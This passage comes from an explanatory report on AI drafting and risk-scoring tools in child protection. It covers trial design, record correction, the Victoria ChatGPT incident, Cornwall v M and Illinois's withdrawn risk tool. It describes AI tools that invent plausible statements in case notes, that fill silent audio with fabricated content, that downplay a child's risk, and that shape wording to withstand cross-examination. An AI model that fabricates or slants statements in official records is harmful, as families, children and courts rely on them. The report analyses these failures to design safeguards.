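- serious errors and omissions in approved notes, checked against recordings from both sets of teams
- time that investigators spend with families
- the share of families whose agreed service starts within 30 days
- whether parents say the note fairly records what they told the investigator
- hospital injuries, later reports and removals

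The agency can check whether the notes change decisions by giving supervisors from elsewhere a mixture of notes drafted by the model and notes typed by caseworkers, and asking what they would do. It should name one main outcome in advance and, if it plans to combine several outcomes into an index, publish the formula then too.

### How many children would it take?

Suppose 2 per cent of children have a hospital visit for an injury during the follow-up, and the agency hopes the tool will reduce that to 1.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent level, it needs about 10,800 children in each arm. The formula multiplies 7.85, a constant set by those two percentages, by the sum of the two variances and divides by the square of the difference:

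7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

Because the difference is squared, small effects become very expensive to detect. The table applies the same formula to four invented changes.

| Measure | Without tool | With tool | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 10% | 6% | 720 notes |
| Agreed service starts within 30 days | 40% | 45% | 1,530 families |
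| Child has an injury visit | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 children |
| Child has an injury visit | 2% | 1.8% | 73,100 children |

The net gain in the last row is two in every thousand, the same as in the example of 1,000 referrals. A tool could be well worth having even if its effect were too small for any single county to detect.

Randomising by team raises these sample sizes, because children who share a team also share a supervisor, a neighbourhood and a local hospital. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of children per team and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between teams. With 200 children per team and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, and 10,800 becomes roughly 32,300 in each arm. A staggered trial can need somewhat fewer children because each team also serves as its own comparison.

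The second Stanford evaluation covered about 20,000 children over 17 months in Allegheny. At that rate, the county would need more than four years to enroll 32,300 children in each of two trial arms, and many of them would never have a visit for the software to write up. Several agencies would have to run the same trial and pool their results. To do that, they would first have to agree on what counts as an injury visit and how long to follow each child.

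One agency could collect the smaller samples in the table within a year, even after the correction for teams. Fewer errors in the notes would not prove that children are safer, just as a high AUC does not. But if the drafted notes contain more serious errors than the typed ones in the second quarter, the agency should halt the rollout then, without waiting for the injury figures.

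## Correcting records, answering for errors and withdrawing a system

Halting a rollout stops a drafting tool from adding new errors, but the old ones stay in families' files, where staff and lawyers keep copying them. Whether anyone can remove them depends on how soon someone notices them and what records the agency has kept.

### One sentence in four documents

Suppose the draft note of the visit to the two children includes the sentence "The children are frightened at night". Nobody said this, but it sounds plausible, and the investigator approves the note. The table shows what happens to the sentence in an invented case where the software deletes recordings after 30 days.

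| Day | Document | What the sentence has become | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Case note | "The children are frightened at night." | The investigator, or the mother and children if someone reads it to them |
| 45 | Assessment | "Both children report fear when left alone." | The mother, or a supervisor who asks when they said so |
| 120 | Report to the court | "The children have suffered emotional harm through lack of supervision." | The mother's lawyer, the children's representative or the judge |
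| 800 | Summary for a new worker | "Previous emotional harm." | Only someone who goes back to the note |

The sentence becomes less accurate each time someone reuses it. The assessment presents a description as something the children said, and the court report then describes it as harm. The summary leaves out the detail a reader would need to know what to check.

On day 2 a correction takes a minute, because the investigator can ask the nine-year-old, "I've written down that you and your brother get scared at night. Is that right?" By day 45 the recording has gone, and the mother has only her own account to challenge the note. By day 120 her lawyer can question the investigator, but that may not help much. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) includes a warning that a social worker giving evidence months later may not recognise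 the AI version of a meeting, especially if she did not review it at the time.

Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, calls the loss of the audio potentially "a fatal flaw" in the safeguards (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). She says that tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard, so a court could not settle a dispute about whether a parent spoke of suicide. She adds that some tools use a language model to fill in content where the audio is poor or contains long silences. This makes the text more plausible but also makes fabrications more likely. The agency can lose out too, because a parent who did say something damaging can deny it, knowing no recording exists.

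Police and prosecutors in England already stress the need to keep the original audio when they use AI transcription. The Law Society wants the same safeguard for AI transcripts in the justice system, according to New Law Journal. JUSTICE accepts that any standard for family courts must allow for limits on storage and on how much data an agency holds.

An hour of speech compressed to 32 kilobits a second takes up about 14 megabytes, so recordings of 50,000 one-hour visits a year would need about 720 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Privacy is a larger problem than storage, since the agency would hold thousands of recordings of children in their own homes. Most recordings need to be kept only until the family has had time to challenge the note, but those from possible court cases should be kept until the case and any appeal end. Few people should be able to open the recordings,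 and the system should log everyone who does.

### Keeping enough to explain an error

The recording can show that the sentence is false, but not how it got into the note. The first draft and the edit log show whether the software or the investigator wrote it. The prompt, the template and the model version help the agency find other notes with the same fault. For instance, if the supplier added "describe the emotional impact on the children" to the prompt on 3 March, the agency can search every note since then for feelings that nobody expressed.

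The agency also needs to know where else the sentence appears. If a worker pastes text from a note into an assessment, the system can link the two and alert whoever is responsible for the assessment when someone corrects the note. Without that link, the agency may correct the note on day 50 and still send the false claim to a judge on day 120.

If an agency leaves the original sentence in the file and adds the correction underneath, it preserves an accurate history of the file, but a search tool may retrieve the sentence without the correction. The system should hide superseded text from search and summary tools while keeping it available to auditors and courts.

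*AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who writes online as julia507, describes reports of *M v F*, a 2026 case in which a witness had used AI to help prepare a statement. The judge reportedly did not fully understand how the witness had used it, even after detailed questioning. A log of drafts and edits might have quickly shown how.

### What a family can find out

A mother in Allegheny County can read how the AFST works, but the investigator at her door never sees her family's score and can't tell her what it was. If the tool counted another family's referral by mistake, she would have no reason to suspect it. Correcting the score after the visit would come too late to matter. She would gain more from having the misfiled referral removed from her record, because the tool would otherwise count it again at the next call about her family.

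She can check a generated note much more easily, because she was in the room and knows without any statistics that nobody called the children frightened. British data protection law gives people the right to get a copy of the personal information a council holds about them and to have inaccurate facts corrected. The council normally has a month to answer a request. It can withhold some material, such as information that would cause serious harm or expose another person, and it doesn't have to rewrite a social worker's opinion because a parent disagrees with it. In the United States, a parent's access depends on state law and, once a case reaches court, on what her lawyer can obtain.

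These rights work poorly with drafting software. A request can't recover a deleted recording, and a council that takes the full month to reply could let a recording kept for only 30 days expire before it answers. It should stop the deletion on the day the request arrives. The general prompt is not information about the mother, so she would probably receive the note without the instruction that shaped it. She also has less reason to ask for a recording or a first draft if nobody told her that software wrote the note.

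An agency can solve most of this by acting before she asks. Within a week of the visit, it could send her the note, tell her that software drafted it, and say when the agency will delete the recording. A simple form could let her dispute one sentence without making a formal complaint. If showing her the note would put a child in danger, the agency could give it to an independent reviewer instead.

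Some parents will need help to read their case notes. In *Re B*, a 2026 case about a baby's skull fracture, an English judge used a secure AI tool to summarise her findings in plain bullet points for parents with learning difficulties. According to julia507, every advocate in the case found the summaries immensely useful. An agency could do the same with case notes, though someone would have to check the simpler version too.

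The children may also want the file years later. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, point out that records can help people understand significant events in their lives and seek redress. Almost any sensible policy will have required the recording to be deleted by the time the nine-year-old is 30, so the file has to be corrected while the case is open.

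### The ChatGPT report in Victoria

In December 2023, the department responsible for child protection in Victoria, Australia, reported a privacy incident to the state's information commissioner (OVIC). According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), a worker there had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth explains that the court uses these protection application reports to help decide what a child needs and how serious the risks are.

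Victoria's information commissioner, OVIC, found that a child protection report drafted with ChatGPT contained inaccurate personal information and downplayed the risks to the child. The errors did not change the outcome of the case, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The case worker had also entered sensitive personal information, including a name, into ChatGPT. In September 2024 OVIC held the department responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. It ordered the department to block several generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Copilot, for two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*.

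The error in the Victorian report made a child look safer, whereas the invented sentence about the frightened children would make a mother look worse than she is. An agency can't expect parents to report errors that make their child look safer, so a supervisor or the child's own lawyer has to compare the draft with the original evidence.

Blocking the tools was a sensible response to the disclosure, because a department can't be sure of getting a family's details back once a worker has entered them into a public chatbot. It does less to address the inaccuracy, since an approved and secure tool can understate a risk just as easily. A two-year order from September 2024 would end in late 2026 unless the regulator extended it. The products under those names have changed a great deal in that time, so the department would need to test them before allowing any of them again.

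### Who answers for a false statement

According to a lecture published in April by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools.

In September a family court in Truro heard *Cornwall County Council v M*, which included assessments by an independent social worker, an expert whose conclusions usually carry considerable weight. In her second assessment she disclosed limited use of Copilot but said she had not used it for her analysis. She also told the court that she had checked everything and that any mistakes were hers. Later reports nevertheless contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts, including that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The Transparency Project concludes that she appears not to have reviewed these reports.

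The judge saw no significant issue in her use of Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling. But he explained that an expert's duty to account for anyone else's involvement in a report could extend to AI. The stray remarks were easy to spot, but a false sentence about frightened children would not be. A signed statement that the author reviewed everything would not expose it, though an edit log might.

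The judge also called Copilot a closed, secure tool, although it was on Victoria's list of tools to block. Both views could be right, because Microsoft sells several products under that name and an employer's settings affect where the data go. An agency's policy should name the exact product, account and settings that staff may use.

Professional regulators hold the worker responsible. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from the SSSC, which regulates Scotland's social service workforce, tells staff that they, not the AI, are responsible for their decisions. They should check its output and report inaccuracies to their manager straight away. The Ada Lovelace researchers warn that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for a tool's errors, while employers and policymakers leave them to handle the risks alone.

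England's national guidance of 20 November 2026 at least addresses the role of employers. The Department of Health and Social Care presents it as a single national reference point, with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. The guidance is aimed mainly at councils and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The Department for Education expects further resources to build on it.

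The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties, but councils must follow data protection law and the rules of court anyway. Each council still has to decide for itself whether the investigator or her director answers for the sentence about the frightened children.

The fairest way to assign responsibility for an error is by what each person could have prevented. An investigator should answer for a false statement if she had the recording and enough time to check it. If she had neither, her managers should answer. One manager told the Ada Lovelace researchers they wanted to test whether AI could let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A worker on that schedule could sign every note without being able to check many of them. CASCAIDr similarly says that human review takes up scarce capacity and needs a competent expert. The Victorian regulator made its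 findings against the department, which supports this division of responsibility.

Suppliers can escape all responsibility if the contract doesn't assign it. An agency should make the supplier pay for re-checking notes after any change the supplier made without approval, because the supplier could have avoided that cost by emailing to ask for approval first.

### Why Illinois dropped its risk tool

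Japan's government shelved its national tool after testing it on old cases, but Illinois had to withdraw a tool that was already scoring current cases. In December 2017, the state's child welfare department stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback, a predictive model that Eckerd Connects, a national child welfare provider, had developed in Florida. The department's director, Beverly Walker, told the Chicago Tribune that the tool wasn't "predicting any of the bad cases", according to The Chronicle of Social Change.

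According to Gizmodo, the Tribune found that the software had given 4,100 children a 90 per cent probability of death or serious injury, and 369 children a 100 per cent probability. The software had not flagged two children under the age of two who died after several allegations of abuse.

A 90 per cent risk for 4,100 children, taken literally, means that about 3,700 of them would die or be seriously injured within two years. The department could have compared that figure with its own records before any worker saw a score. Eckerd Connects stood by the model, which it said applied the patterns of past deaths and severe maltreatment to current cases. That sounds more like a measure of how closely a case resembles those past cases than a probability. If so, anyone who read 90 as a percentage chance would have been misled even when the model worked as intended.

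Eckerd blamed the results on the data the department supplied, and said the department had acknowledged multiple errors in it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations. That fits Eckerd's explanation, because a model can't count an earlier allegation that the database hasn't linked to the child.

The two deaths alone were weak evidence against the tool, because every model misses some children. An agency needs to decide beforehand how many misses are too many. Suppose it expects a tool to flag half of the children who later die or suffer critical injuries, and agrees to suspend the tool if it flags no more than one of the next ten such children. The agency would then have about a 1 per cent chance of suspending a tool that performed as expected, and a 74 per cent chance of suspending one that flagged a tenth of all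 children at random.

Such cases are fortunately rare. Allegheny's developers found 21 in about five years, so a county of that size would take more than two years to record ten. Checks on the data and on whether the probabilities are believable can start in the first week, and failing either should be enough to suspend a score.

### When to suspend a drafting system

A drafting system needs the same kind of rules, but with different warning signs. The agency should write these rules into the contract and give someone outside the team that bought the product the power to act on them the same day.

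| Sign | What to do at once | What must happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, prompt or template without approval | Return to the tested version, or to typing | The new version passes the agency's audit |
| An audit finds more serious errors than the agreed limit | Stop using drafts for the type of visit affected | The supplier fixes the fault, and new visits pass |
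| A fabricated statement reaches a court | Tell the court and the parties, and stop using drafts in court reports | The agency finds out how the statement got through and checks similar notes |
| Recordings, first drafts or logs go missing | Stop drafting, because nobody can check the results | The agency shows that it can trace a sample of sentences to their source |
| Staff catch far fewer planted errors | Stop drafting in the teams affected | Staff have more time to check, and the catch rate recovers |
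| A family's data reach a system not cleared to hold them | Block the tool and report the breach | The agency knows where the data went and has closed the gap |

A change of model is the easiest of these to miss, because the screen may look the same afterwards. To prepare, the agency could keep recordings of 300 visits, with the families' permission, and never show them to the supplier. It would run the recordings through each new version and audit the notes that version produces.

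If an agency tests an update on 300 visits, accepting it unless it is clearly worse than the old version is too lenient. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 6 notes and the new one in 12, and both fail on three of the same visits. Then the new version alone fails on nine visits and the old one alone on three. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the agency would find no significant difference and accept an update that had made twice as many serious errors.

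The supplier should instead have to show that the new version is good enough. If the agency will not tolerate serious errors in 3 per cent of notes, it can audit 300 notes and accept the update only if three or fewer contain serious errors. A version with a true error rate of 3 per cent would then pass only about 2 per cent of the time. However, a good version with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail about a third of the time. Auditing 1,000 notes and allowing up to 20 serious errors would prevent almost all of those failures and still stop nearly every version with a rate of 3 per cent.

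The agency should also repeat the name-swap test and the planted-error test. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but treat some families worse, or write so smoothly that staff overlook more of the mistakes that remain.

### After the agency switches it off

Screeners stop seeing a risk score once an agency withdraws it, but text from a withdrawn drafting system stays in the files. Suppose a faulty version drafts notes for six weeks before anyone notices. At 50,000 notes a year, that is about 5,800 notes, and if 2 per cent contain a serious error, about 115 could mislead the next reader.

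Checking every note against its recording, at an hour each, would take three people more than a year. The agency should start with families whose cases are in court, then check the notes on children in care and other open cases. It should tell those families and their lawyers which notes came from the faulty version, without waiting to confirm an error in each one. If the software deletes audio after 30 days, the recordings from the first 12 days will already be gone, so staff will have to check those notes with the people who were there.

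If the agency suspends the tool, investigators will also have to go back to typing their own notes the next morning. They may not have time if managers have used the hours saved to give them more cases, and the agency will then be reluctant to suspend the tool however bad the audit results are. Having investigators type their own notes for one week a year would show whether the agency could cope without the tool.
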